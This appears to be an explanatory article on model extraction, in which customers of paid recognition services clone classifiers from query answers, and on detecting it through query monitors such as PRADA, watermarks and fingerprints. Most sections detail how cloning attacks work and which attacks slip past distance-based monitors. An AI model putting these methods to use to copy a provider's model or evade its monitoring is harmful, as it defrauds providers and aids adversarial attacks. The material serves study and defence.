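# Detecting cloned recognition models: query monitoring, watermarks and fingerprints

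## Recognition services, their copies, and when copying can be detected

A recognizer is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as an image, a face or a recording, to a class or an identity. Training a good one takes many labelled examples, and companies that have paid for this work often sell access to the model while keeping it on their own machines. A customer sends an input over a network, the company (the provider) returns an answer, and the customer typically pays per query. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell machine learning this way, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

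The arrangement protects the model file but not its behaviour, because every answer is a potential training example. A customer (the attacker) who sends enough inputs and records the answers can train a second model (the clone) on the pairs to imitate the original. Researchers call this an extraction attack, model stealing or cloning. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes it from stealing the file from the provider's servers, since extraction needs no access to the original's weights, training data or internal design, and the clone's design can differ from the original's.

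A traffic-sign classifier is a convenient running example because researchers have attacked such models for a decade. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained one on 36,629 photographs from GTSRB, a public collection of road-sign images in 43 classes. It classified about 95% of the test photographs correctly. Suppose a provider sells access to this model, and one customer, a maker of dashboard cameras, uploads a photograph and gets back the label "stop".

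### What the service returns

That one-word answer is a hard label, which gives only the most likely class. A soft label gives a probability for every class, say 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield", 0.03 for "no entry" and the last 0.01 spread over the other forty signs. The small probabilities help an attacker because they show which signs the original treats as similar. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes adding noise to a suspicious customer's answers, says this similarity information is why a clone can learn from far fewer queries with soft labels than with hard ones. Hard labels are still enough for copying if the attacker can send more queries.

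A face service usually compares photographs instead of sorting them into a fixed list of classes. A network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that two pictures of the same person lie close together. The service compares the embeddings and gives the customer a score. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a face-comparison call that by default returns only faces with a similarity of 80% or more. Its published response format for searching a collection of faces includes a similarity score for each match but no embedding.

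Withholding the embedding helps the provider, because embeddings give a copier more information than labels do, as *ModelShield* (2024), a paper on language models, notes. But a score still reveals something about the embeddings behind it. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack aimed at impersonating an enrolled person. The attack uses a commercial service's confidence score to estimate the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

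Speech services return either a transcript or, if the task is to tell who is speaking, a score similar to a face service's. A transcript has no fixed list of possible answers, so "the same answer" must be defined more loosely, for instance as the share of words on which two models agree. The definitions below assume a fixed list of classes, as with traffic signs.

### Task accuracy and fidelity

Two numbers describe how good a clone is. Task accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Write f for the original, g for the clone, x for a test input and y for the true class of that input. Over n test inputs:

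- task accuracy of the clone = (number of inputs with g(x) = y) / n
- fidelity of the clone = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / n

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* that measuring fidelity requires no true labels. Anyone who can query both models can therefore measure it on any inputs.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose the original correctly reads 60 of 100 difficult photographs of signs, shot at dusk or half hidden by snow. Clone A and clone B are hypothetical.

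| | Both right | Only the clone right | Both wrong, same answer | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone A | 55 | 35 | 0 | 90% | 55% |
| Clone B | 57 | 0 | 38 | 57% | 95% |

On the remaining photographs, the clone either misses a sign that the original reads correctly or makes a different mistake. Clone A reads signs better than Clone B, which reads them poorly, but only Clone B is an excellent copy of the original, because it also reproduces the original's errors.

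The gap cannot be this wide on easy photographs. If the original has accuracy a and the other model has accuracy b, their agreement is at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b|. Two sign classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must therefore agree on at least 90% of the test photographs, even if they were built independently. If a competitor's model agrees with a provider's own on 92% of ordinary street scenes, that is very weak evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because a competent model trained separately is less likely to repeat the original's mistakes.

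Clones repeat only some of the original's mistakes. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained clones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using hard labels only. One original was 91.76% accurate. A clone with a larger network, trained on the original's answers to 45,000 images, reached 96.29% but agreed with the original on only 91.95% of test images. The clone started from weights pre-trained on a much larger image collection, which probably explains its higher accuracy. The published figures imply that it reproduced about 98% of the original's right answers and about 19% of its wrong ones. When clone and original had the same design, the share of reproduced errors ranged from 21% to 51%.

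Part of the shortfall comes from chance in the training process, such as the random starting weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the original's complete training data and training settings, but the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. Since even a copy can differ from the original on some inputs, a test of a suspect model has to check whether it matches the original more closely than a separately trained model would.

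### Why attackers copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for attackers, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to save money. The camera maker may want to stop paying for every photograph, or to sell its own sign-reading service at a lower price without collecting and labelling the training images. The saving can be large. In the setting the paper studied, the original had learned from a billion labelled images, while the attacker had part of a public collection of 1.3 million and treated them as unlabelled. A thief wants the copy to be accurate and would prefer not to reproduce the original's errors.

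The second kind of attacker wants to fool the original model and uses a clone to prepare the attack. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often invisible to a person, that makes a recognizer give a wrong answer. A good alteration is much easier to compute when the attacker can inspect a model's internal parameters, as they can with a clone. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the method with hard labels alone in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a local copy of a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, altered images to fool the copy, and found that the hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. The paper opens with the example of a stop sign that a classifier takes for a yield sign, and *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, credits Papernot and colleagues with the first attack of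 this kind on traffic-sign classification.

RAND's *Model Extraction* compares cloned models to training ranges. Practice on a clone happens offline, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the original model's access controls and usage limits no longer apply to it.

The clone that agrees most with the original is not always the best one for preparing altered images that the original will misclassify. Juuti and colleagues found this with clones of their traffic-sign classifier. They made each clone with about 110,000 queries, starting from ten real photographs per class and generating the rest. One way of generating queries gave a clone that scored 62.5% on agreement over ordinary test photographs (an average that gives every class equal weight), but only 27.5% of the altered images prepared on it caused the original to assign the intended wrong class. With another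 method, 84.8% of the altered images worked, even though the clone scored just 47.6% on agreement.

This is probably because rehearsal depends on how the two models treat altered images, which agreement on ordinary photographs does little to predict. Soft labels also helped rehearsal more than they helped agreement. With 50 real photographs per class and no generated ones, they raised the share of alterations that worked on traffic signs from 25% to 35%, while across the experiments with real images they improved agreement by at most three percentage points. The networks were small by present standards, so the exact figures may not hold for a current service. But a clone too inaccurate to sell can still be dangerous, because an attacker can rehearse on it.

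### What each side sees

According to Wang and colleagues, the provider can see every query, the account that sent it, the network address, the timing, and its own model's confidence scores. The provider has these scores even if the customer receives only a hard label. For example, it can log 0.51 for "stop" and 0.48 for "yield" but return only "stop". It also has the original model's training images and can compare incoming photographs with them.

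The provider cannot see why a customer sends queries. A mapping company that wants to read every sign in a country from its street photographs will send a huge and varied stream of images, and so may an attacker. Wang and colleagues state that a provider cannot reliably separate extraction traffic from heavy legitimate use. Storing the answers does not identify an attacker either, since honest customers also store them. Only an attacker uses the answers to train a second model, and the provider cannot observe this because it happens on the attacker's computers.

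The attacker sees only the answers to its own inputs. It normally knows the task, since customers have to know that the service reads traffic signs, but it cannot see the weights, the training images, or other customers' queries and answers. Some attackers know more, and Zhao and colleagues include those who know part of the original model's design or have data similar to its training set. The attacker may not know whether anyone is examining its queries.

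As for the clone, usually nobody but the attacker sees it until the attacker offers it to others.

### During the querying, or afterwards

This gives the provider two chances to notice the copying. The first is while the queries arrive, when it can use a query monitor, software that examines incoming queries for signs of an extraction attack. An alarm can still limit the damage if it comes before the attacker has used up its query budget, the number of queries it can send. Only a provider that keeps its logs can run the monitor again months later with a better method, and by then the attacker already has the answers.

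The second occasion comes when a suspect model turns up, for example in a rival's cheaper service. The provider, or an expert acting for it, then sends chosen inputs to the suspect and studies its answers for evidence of copying. The test may look for a watermark, which is behaviour that the provider added on purpose so that a clone would inherit it. It may instead look for a fingerprint, which is behaviour that the original already had and that a model trained independently for the same task, without the provider's answers, would not share. Zhao and colleagues call the first occasion attack detection and the second ownership verification in their classification of defences. Oliynyk and colleagues caution in their 2023 survey that neither protects a model on its own. The owner learns that someone is trying to steal the model or has already done so, but still has to act.

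Suspicious traffic points to an account but does not prove that anyone trained a clone. When a suspect model behaves like the original, that is evidence of a clone, but it does not identify the account that collected the answers.

A clone kept private can be caught only on the first occasion, because testing a suspect model's behaviour requires somebody to give it inputs and read its outputs. If the camera maker runs its clone on its own servers to sort its own footage, the provider has nothing to query. It may notice that a large customer has stopped buying, but that has many innocent explanations. The attacker who rehearses on a clone has even less reason to show it to anyone. In the actual attack, the original receives only a handful of photographs that look normal to a person but that it misreads, and the provider never gets access to the clone that helped to make them. A watermark in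 such a clone may be intact but useless. Only a leak, a lawsuit or a later decision to sell the clone would make detection on the second occasion possible, and a provider cannot count on any of those.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Judging a query monitor requires both its detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary accounts that do. For example, a provider could measure both by testing the monitor on 50 accounts that its own staff use to copy the model and on 2,000 ordinary customer accounts.

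| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying accounts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary accounts | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The detection rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. Each rate uses only one row. The share of alarms that are correct, here 45 out of 85, uses both rows, so it depends on how rare attackers are among the customers.

Some monitors judge windows of traffic, such as one account's queries over a day. A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per window can still wrongly flag most of a provider's regular customers within a few months. If the daily rate is 1% and the days are independent, an honest customer has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred days (1 − 0.99^100).

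The detection rate and false positive rate also depend on the attacks and customers in the test. Juuti and colleagues reported a 100% detection rate and no false positives for their monitor, tested against extraction attacks that others had already published. Both rates need to be measured again for later attacks or for customers with more unusual query patterns.

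## How queries are turned into a copy, and what traces they leave

An extraction attack on a recognizer is usually a loop. The attacker gathers some inputs, queries the original, trains a clone on the answers, and uses the clone to choose or make the next inputs. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes a version that starts from a small set of natural images and runs until the attacker uses up the query budget. The provider sees only the queries, and whether they look suspicious depends mostly on where the attacker got the inputs.

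### Solving for the weights

An attacker can copy one kind of model without any training. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on logistic classifiers, which are far simpler than the networks behind modern image services. A logistic classifier with two features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability p:

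p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The attacker can compute the left-hand side, the log-odds, from the probability that the service returns. The right-hand side is a linear expression with three unknowns, so three queries are enough:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
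| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

The constant is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. The attacker now has the model itself and can calculate, without another query, that the original would return 0.881 at (3, 1). Outputs rounded to three decimals give a weight of 0.9997 instead of 1, but Amazon's service at the time returned 16 significant digits.

Copying a logistic classifier with d features takes d + 1 queries, as long as the inputs are linearly independent (none repeats information contained in the others). With c classes, there are c(d + 1) unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Amazon's live service with a model they had trained there to read handwritten digits from 64 numbers per image. With ten classes, the model had 650 unknowns. The attack used 650 queries, took 70 seconds, cost seven cents, and produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested.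 The number of queries does not depend on how much data the provider trained on, so a provider that charges small fees may struggle to recover a large training bill.

The inputs in such an attack can be random numbers that the attacker picks in advance and sends as one batch. For an image service, these inputs would be images that look like television static.

This method doesn't work on deep networks. Their layers make the equations non-linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution by gradual adjustment. The search can stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit although the copy still differs from the original. Tramèr and colleagues got close with a tiny network, reaching 99.96% agreement with 11,125 queries for 2,225 unknowns, or five queries per unknown. At that rate, it would take more than 100 million queries to copy one of the image classifiers that Oliynyk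 and colleagues copied in 2025, which has about 21 million parameters. This is a rough extrapolation, and the real number is probably higher. According to *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020), the attacker must also know the exact design of the network, since otherwise there are no equations to write down.

Hard labels give the attacker only inequalities, even for the logistic classifier. If the service returns only "class 1" at (1, 0), the attacker learns that w₁ + b is positive, which is true for infinitely many weights. The attacker can still find the boundary between the classes by taking two inputs with different labels, querying the point halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the gap. For the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this took about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 41 when the service returned probabilities. It also leaves an unusual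 run of inputs along a straight line that get closer and closer together.

They also tried training a copy on the hard labels. Reaching over 99% agreement with the original took 827 well-chosen queries on average for logistic classifiers and about 108,000 for small neural networks. Training on answers is less exact than solving equations, but it works on networks of any size and doesn't require the attacker to know the original's design. The attacks on modern recognizers are variations on this method.

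### Where the inputs come from

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, compiled the data, answers and query budgets that the main attacks used. The figures are now out of date, especially those in the bottom row, but they still show how many more queries an attacker used to need without suitable images. The budgets below are for CIFAR-10. Logits are a network's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, and they give an attacker at least as much information as soft labels. The last column describes what a provider would see.

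| Attack | Data the attacker has | Answers used | Queries | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-supervised extraction | Many unlabelled images of the task | Hard labels | Under 10,000 | A short stream of ordinary images |
| Active learning | Unlabelled images of the task | Hard labels | 1,000–9,000 | Ordinary images, many of them borderline |
| Knockoff Nets | Unrelated natural photographs | Logits | 1,000–50,000 | Real photographs of the wrong things |
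| CopycatCNN | Unrelated natural photographs | Hard labels | 1,000–50,000 | Real photographs of the wrong things |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | A few real images of the task | Hard labels | 10,000–150,000 | Near-copies of earlier inputs |
| Data-free extraction | None | Logits | 20 million | Noise-like images in enormous numbers |

**Jacobian-based augmentation** was used to attack MetaMind's classifier in 2016. Suppose the camera maker has ten photographs of each of the 43 traffic signs. It queries the original model with them and trains a rough clone on the answers. For each photograph, it computes how the clone's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. The camera maker then shifts every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount λ, choosing the direction that changes the clone's output most. The new image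 looks almost the same to a person, but it lies closer to a place where the clone switches from one sign to another. Querying the original with this image helps show whether it switches there too.

Each round produces one new image for every image already in the set, so the set doubles. Ten photographs of each of 43 signs make 430, and eight doublings make 110,080, about the number of queries Juuti and colleagues used to train their traffic-sign clones. The doubling also leaves a trace, because every new image lies at the same distance from its parent. If an image has n pixel values and each moves by λ, that distance is λ√n, whatever the picture shows. Photographs from ordinary customers are not spaced so regularly. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* also tests a cruder method that shifts only a picture's brightness and colour balance. That would be harder to tell from normal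 use, because a dashboard camera produces similar variations at dusk.

**Natural proxy images** let an attacker clone a sign classifier without collecting pictures of traffic signs. Knockoff Nets and CopycatCNN take a public collection of unlabelled photographs, query the original on them, and train the clone on its answers. Even photographs of dogs and kitchens can teach the clone to read signs, because the original has to answer with one of its 43 classes whatever image it receives. If it assigns a red balloon 0.5 for "stop" and 0.3 for "no entry", those scores reveal something about the colours and shapes it responds to.

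Hard labels leave out much of this information. Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison of published attacks includes an experiment in which a clone trained on 100,000 unrelated photographs reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with soft labels but 53.6% with hard ones. Later attacks have narrowed the gap, and one reached about 83% with 30,000 hard labels.

These photographs are real and unrelated to one another, so the distances between them are not unusual. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, this is why monitoring distances fails to catch attacks that use only natural images. A provider could instead check what the photographs show and notice that a customer of a sign-reading service keeps sending pictures without signs, though a customer with a badly aimed camera would do the same.

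**Active learning** is a way of choosing which images to query from an unlabelled pool that is too large to query in full. The attacker queries a small random batch, trains a clone, and then picks the images on which the clone is least certain, for instance those where "yield" and "stop" get nearly equal probabilities. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* mentions disagreement as another criterion, and an attacker who trains several clones can query the images they label differently.

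How much this helps depends on the query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues compared it with random choice on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using computer-generated images. With 10,000 or 20,000 queries, it raised the clone's accuracy in every test, by 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points. With 1,000 or 5,000, it lowered accuracy in half of the tests. They suggest that a clone trained on so few images cannot yet rank the rest sensibly. The method leaves only a faint trace, since every query is an ordinary image of the task. If the original model is also uncertain about images chosen this way, the provider would see more low-confidence answers than usual for that account. But a legitimate customer might produce the same pattern by handling easy photographs with its own software and sending only the hard ones to the service.

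**Semi-supervised extraction** needs the fewest queries, because the clone also learns from images that the attacker never sends to the provider. The attacker again has many unlabelled images of the task, but queries only a small sample. The clone learns the right answers from that sample. On the remaining images, it learns to be consistent, so that a photograph it reads as "yield" should still be read that way after the attacker shifts it slightly or flips it (flipping would be a mistake for signs that point left or right). In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attack that Jagielski and colleagues published in 2019 reached 90.6% accuracy and 91.4% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries and soft labels. The original model was 95.75% accurate.

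An order for a thousand photographs of traffic signs is unremarkable. The camera maker in the running example could also get the data easily, since it owns plenty of street footage. Images from the same field as the original's training data are probably the most realistic resource for an attacker, yet only 18% of the 44 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used them. Much of the research on copying concerns attackers with less suitable data than a competitor would have.

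### Copying without any images

Data-free extraction was designed for attackers who have no images of their own to send as queries. *FlowGuard* (2026) summarises how it works, using the attacks MAZE and DisGUIDE as examples. Alongside the clone, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The attacker adjusts the generator to produce images on which the clone and the original disagree, then adjusts the clone to agree with the original on those images, and repeats both steps.

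Adjusting the generator is difficult because the attacker must know which way to change an image to increase the disagreement. This requires the original's rates of change, which the attacker cannot compute from outside. MAZE and a similar attack called DFME estimate them by querying an image and slightly altered versions of it, then comparing the answers. As the table shows, the attack needs logits or soft labels, because a tiny alteration shifts the probabilities but hardly ever changes the top class. It also needs millions of queries, because each generated image requires several more to measure the slope around it. The provider would receive groups of nearly identical images that resemble nothing in particular.

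The volume of queries is conspicuous by itself. Twenty million queries is 400 for each photograph in CIFAR-10's training set. At the prices Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon in 2016, they would have cost $2,000, and sending them one after another would have taken 23 days at the response time they measured. $2,000 is cheap for a thief, but the traffic is a bigger problem because few honest customers send 10 queries a second around the clock for three weeks.

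Later attacks measure slopes on the attacker's own clones instead of on the original. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, train several clones at once and have the generator look for images on which the clones disagree. If one clone gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, at least one of them must differ from the original, so the image is worth a query. Because the attacker can compute the clones' slopes privately, hard labels are enough, and the bundles of near-identical images should disappear from the provider's logs. A monitor built to find those bundles would probably miss newer attacks.

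Each time the generator changes, the clone trains on a different sort of image, and its accuracy on real photographs swings up and down. Nguyen and colleagues ran the best earlier method against a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the clone's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real photographs can't measure these swings and so doesn't know when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, MetaDFME, makes the generator keep features that its images had in earlier rounds. They report steadier accuracy, up to 10.3 percentage points higher than with the earlier method.

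The query images also change in appearance during an attack. Yuan and colleagues start with random noise, train a clone on the original model's answers, use the clone to make images that it classifies as intended, and repeat the process. They argue that the images gradually come to cover the same range as the original's private training data. If so, a provider's best chance of noticing the attack is near the beginning, before the clone is any good. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this phase the "cold start" and treats it as wasted money, because a generator with random weights produces only noise.

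### What pre-trained models change

*DiMEx* avoids the noise by starting from a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that makes pictures from written descriptions. Someone else has already trained it on a huge number of images, so even the first query can look like a photograph. The attacker then searches the images the generator can make for the most useful ones.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, skip the search. They prompt an online image generator with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and train a clone on the pictures, using the class names as labels. They query the original model only after this training. They send it some of the pictures, once each, and use the hard labels it returns to adjust the clone.

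In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the clone was already 80.6% accurate before the first query. Its accuracy was 81.5% after 5,000 queries according to the results table (87% according to a sentence elsewhere in the paper) and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the original. Older generator-based attacks reached at most 12.6% with 5,000 queries, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The new attack therefore needs far fewer queries, as the paper claims, but most of the clone's ability came from the image generator rather than the original, so it is debatable how much the attacker has stolen. The provider's answers mattered more with 100 classes, where the clone started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% after 150,000 queries.

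A provider who later suspects such a model may find it hard to show that it was copied. A clone that learned most of its skill elsewhere may well have inherited little of the original's particular behaviour, and a competitor could have built a model nearly as good without sending any queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues achieved a similar reduction in queries, also with generated pictures and hard labels. With 10,000 queries and active learning, their clone agreed with a CIFAR-10 classifier on 78.6% of test images and was 78.5% accurate. An older data-free attack in their comparison used 20 million hard labels to reach 78.7% accuracy. They also call their own attack data-free, but this is a loose use of the term because the image generator had learned from vast numbers of real pictures. Some older attacks produced better copies, including one that reached 87.9% accuracy with eight million hard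 labels. The owner of a clone trained on generated pictures can also overestimate how well it works on real ones. After 1,000 queries, one of their clones scored 93% on generated images it had not seen and 66% on real images.

The clone can be pre-trained as well. Instead of starting with random weights, the attacker takes a freely available network that already distinguishes many kinds of objects and adapts it to the provider's answers. Oliynyk and colleagues compared both approaches on real CIFAR-10 images, again with hard labels. After 1,000 queries, a clone trained from scratch agreed with the original on 50.4% of test images, while a pre-trained one agreed on 81.3%. The clone trained from scratch needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to reach that level. The two networks also differed in design, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap. Pre-training may also help less with specialised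 images such as German road signs, which are uncommon in the collections used for pre-training, unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

Pre-training also seems to make altered images less useful to a thief. Oliynyk and colleagues tested a method related to Jacobian-based augmentation. The attacker changes an image just enough to change the clone's answer, then sends it as a query. With pre-trained clones and generated pictures, this lowered the clone's accuracy in 10 of 15 settings. Altered images may still help an attacker who wants a clone for rehearsing attacks, but a thief with a pre-trained network can send normal-looking pictures instead. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a monitor shouldn't flag normal-looking pictures, since any rule that did so would also flag honest customers.

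The proportions of classes in the queries may also reveal copying. Shi and colleagues pick the same number of pictures for every class, and MetaDFME rewards its generator for balanced classes. Real streets have some signs far more often than others, so a customer who submits as many wild-animal warnings as speed limits is probably choosing pictures by class. An attacker can easily avoid this by copying natural proportions, so this clue only helps detect careless attackers.

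In all of these studies, the researchers attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, using small photographs or standard image sets of everyday objects. The results show that an attacker with a pre-trained generator can work with thousands of queries instead of millions, but they don't establish how many it would take to copy a commercial service.

### Faces and voices

There is much less evidence for faces. The clearest published case is again from Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied a single-layer model that assigned a photograph to one of 40 people. The model had 412,160 unknown weights. With 41,216 queries and soft labels, they recovered a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by about 0.001 on average. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people from the training data. This took about a twentieth of the queries they would have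 needed to reconstruct the faces directly from the service.

Modern face services compare embeddings instead. A search found no published tests of copying such a service, but related work suggests what an attack would involve. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper about reconstructing faces from embeddings, states that many commercial services expose either embeddings or similarity scores. If the service returns embeddings, the attacker can train a clone to produce the same list of numbers for the same photograph, without names or labels. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (2024) describes a 2022 attack, StolenEncoder, that copies embedding networks in this way from unlabelled data. The attacker's queries would be photographs of faces, as ordinary users' queries are.

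If the service returns only scores, each answer covers a pair of photographs. The attacker could train a clone so that its embeddings of the two photographs are as similar as the score indicates. A thousand photographs form 499,500 pairs, and the attacker would not need to query them all. With Amazon's default threshold of 80%, most pairs of strangers would yield hardly any information, so an attacker would probably lower it. The attacker would probably also compare the same photographs with many different people, as a police force does when searching for one suspect. Nobody appears to have measured how many scores it takes to train a usable copy, and the numbers of queries used to copy ten-class image models are no guide.

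Prompting an image generator with class names doesn't work well for face recognition either. A public generator can make "a photo of a stop sign", but if a service identifies a company's 300 employees, the generator can't produce their faces from their names. The attacker can still generate invented faces and record the embeddings or scores the service returns for them. It is an open question whether a clone trained on invented faces would distinguish real people as well as the original does.

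Researchers have published some work on speech, but again not on the most common service. *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models* (2022) copies large models that turn sound into representations, equivalent to embeddings, which developers use to build other tools. Its authors believed it was the first attempt to steal a large speech model. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022) covers models that identify who is speaking, which resemble image classifiers when the list of speakers is fixed.

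A search likewise found no published extraction test on services that return transcripts, but there is no obvious technical obstacle to such an attack. An attacker could train a speech recognizer on recordings paired with the transcripts the service returns. Recordings are easy to get, and open pre-trained speech models would give the attacker a head start similar to the one in image recognition. An attacker who uploaded podcasts would look much like a customer who wanted them transcribed. It is not known how many hours of audio an attacker would need to reproduce a commercial service's accuracy, let alone its mistakes.

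## Monitoring the distances between one account's queries

The synthetic pictures from Jacobian-based augmentation are more regularly spaced than an ordinary customer's photographs. A query monitor can look for this difference by measuring the distances between one account's pictures, without analyzing what they show.

Juuti and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, PRADA, and published it together with their attacks on the traffic-sign classifier. PRADA measures the Euclidean distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. It needs only the queries from each account and the hard labels that the original gave them, not examples of attacks or access to the original's training data.

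The idea comes from geometry, where the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Pixel values are bounded too, so Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between an honest customer's pictures to form roughly a bell curve. An attack that mixes real photographs with synthetic ones should add a spike at whatever distance its algorithm uses.

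The geometric argument doesn't quite fit PRADA, which records the distance from each new picture to the nearest of many earlier ones, not the distance between two random pictures. The measured distances support the method better. Legitimate queries to a digit classifier and to the traffic-sign classifier gave nearly bell-shaped histograms, while attacks produced clear spikes.

### How PRADA reaches a decision

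For each account, PRADA keeps a list of distances, D. It also keeps a "growing set" G for every class, which holds some of the earlier pictures that the original assigned to that class. When a new picture arrives, PRADA goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the class that the original gave the picture.
2. If the growing set for that class is empty, the picture becomes its first member, the set's inclusion threshold T starts at 0, and D stays as it was.
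3. Otherwise, PRADA computes the distance from the new picture to every member of the set and adds the smallest of these, the minimum distance, to D.
4. If the minimum distance is greater than T, the picture joins the set. PRADA then recalculates T as the mean minus the standard deviation of the distances at which the members joined, counting the first member's distance as 0. T can rise but never fall.
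5. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the rest, and raises an alarm if W is below a detection threshold δ.

The inclusion threshold saves memory because a near-copy of a stored picture adds a distance to D but isn't added to the growing set. Leaving out the outliers prevents a few odd photographs from distorting the bell curve of an honest customer's distances, since 99.7% of the values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

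The Shapiro-Wilk statistic measures how well a list of numbers fits a normal distribution. Sort the n distances from the smallest, x₍₁₎, to the largest, x₍ₙ₎, and write x̄ for their mean. Then:

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + a₂x₍₂₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

The constants a₁ to aₙ depend on the average positions of the sorted values in a normal sample and are listed in published tables. W is close to 1 if the distances fit a normal distribution and lower if they don't. Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests and chose this one because it gave the largest difference between honest and attack queries.

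PRADA repeats the test after every query. In the published algorithm, the alarm switches off if W rises back to δ or above, so a provider should log the first alarm instead of checking the current status later.

### A worked example

Suppose the camera maker uploads six photographs, then slightly altered copies of five of them, and the original model labels all eleven images "stop". The distances here are invented.

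| Query | Minimum distance | T before | Joins the growing set? | T after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph 1 | none | none | Yes | 0 |
| Photograph 2 | 8 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Photograph 3 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 1.7 |
| Photograph 4 | 12 | 1.7 | Yes | 2.9 |
| Photograph 5 | 9 | 2.9 | Yes | 3.7 |
| Photograph 6 | 11 | 3.7 | Yes | 4.4 |
| Altered copies 1 to 5 | 2 each | 4.4 | No | 4.4 |

After photograph 3, for instance, the members have joined at distances of 0, 8 and 10. These distances have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.3, so T is 1.7.

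The real monitor would wait for more than 100 distances, but the arithmetic is the same with fewer. After the six photographs, D contains 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10 and the squared differences from it add up to 10. For five values, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646, so the sum in the numerator is:

0.6646 × (12 − 8) + 0.2413 × (11 − 9) = 3.141

W is therefore 3.141² / 10 = 0.987. This is above 0.87, one of the values of δ that Juuti and colleagues used for traffic signs, so there is no alarm at that setting.

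The altered copies add five distances of 2. The mean falls to 6 and the squared differences add up to 170. None of the ten distances is far enough from the mean to count as an outlier. With the constants for ten values, the sum is:

0.5739 × (12 − 2) + 0.3291 × (11 − 2) + 0.2141 × (10 − 2) + 0.1224 × (9 − 2) + 0.0399 × (8 − 2) = 11.51

Now W is 11.51² / 170 = 0.779, which is below 0.87, and PRADA raises an alarm.

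The test raises the alarm because the distances now form two clusters, regardless of their size. If the first five distances had all been one fifth as large, W would still have been 0.987. An account that sends only very similar pictures can pass the test as long as the distances between them form a single bell curve.

### The test on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on the traffic-sign classifier and on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran four attacks. The first, based on Tramèr and colleagues' work, sent random images and then points chosen along lines between them. The second was ordinary Jacobian-based augmentation. Juuti and colleagues devised the other two themselves. One was a variant of Jacobian-based augmentation that altered each picture towards a randomly chosen class, and the other was the cruder method that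 changes only brightness and colour.

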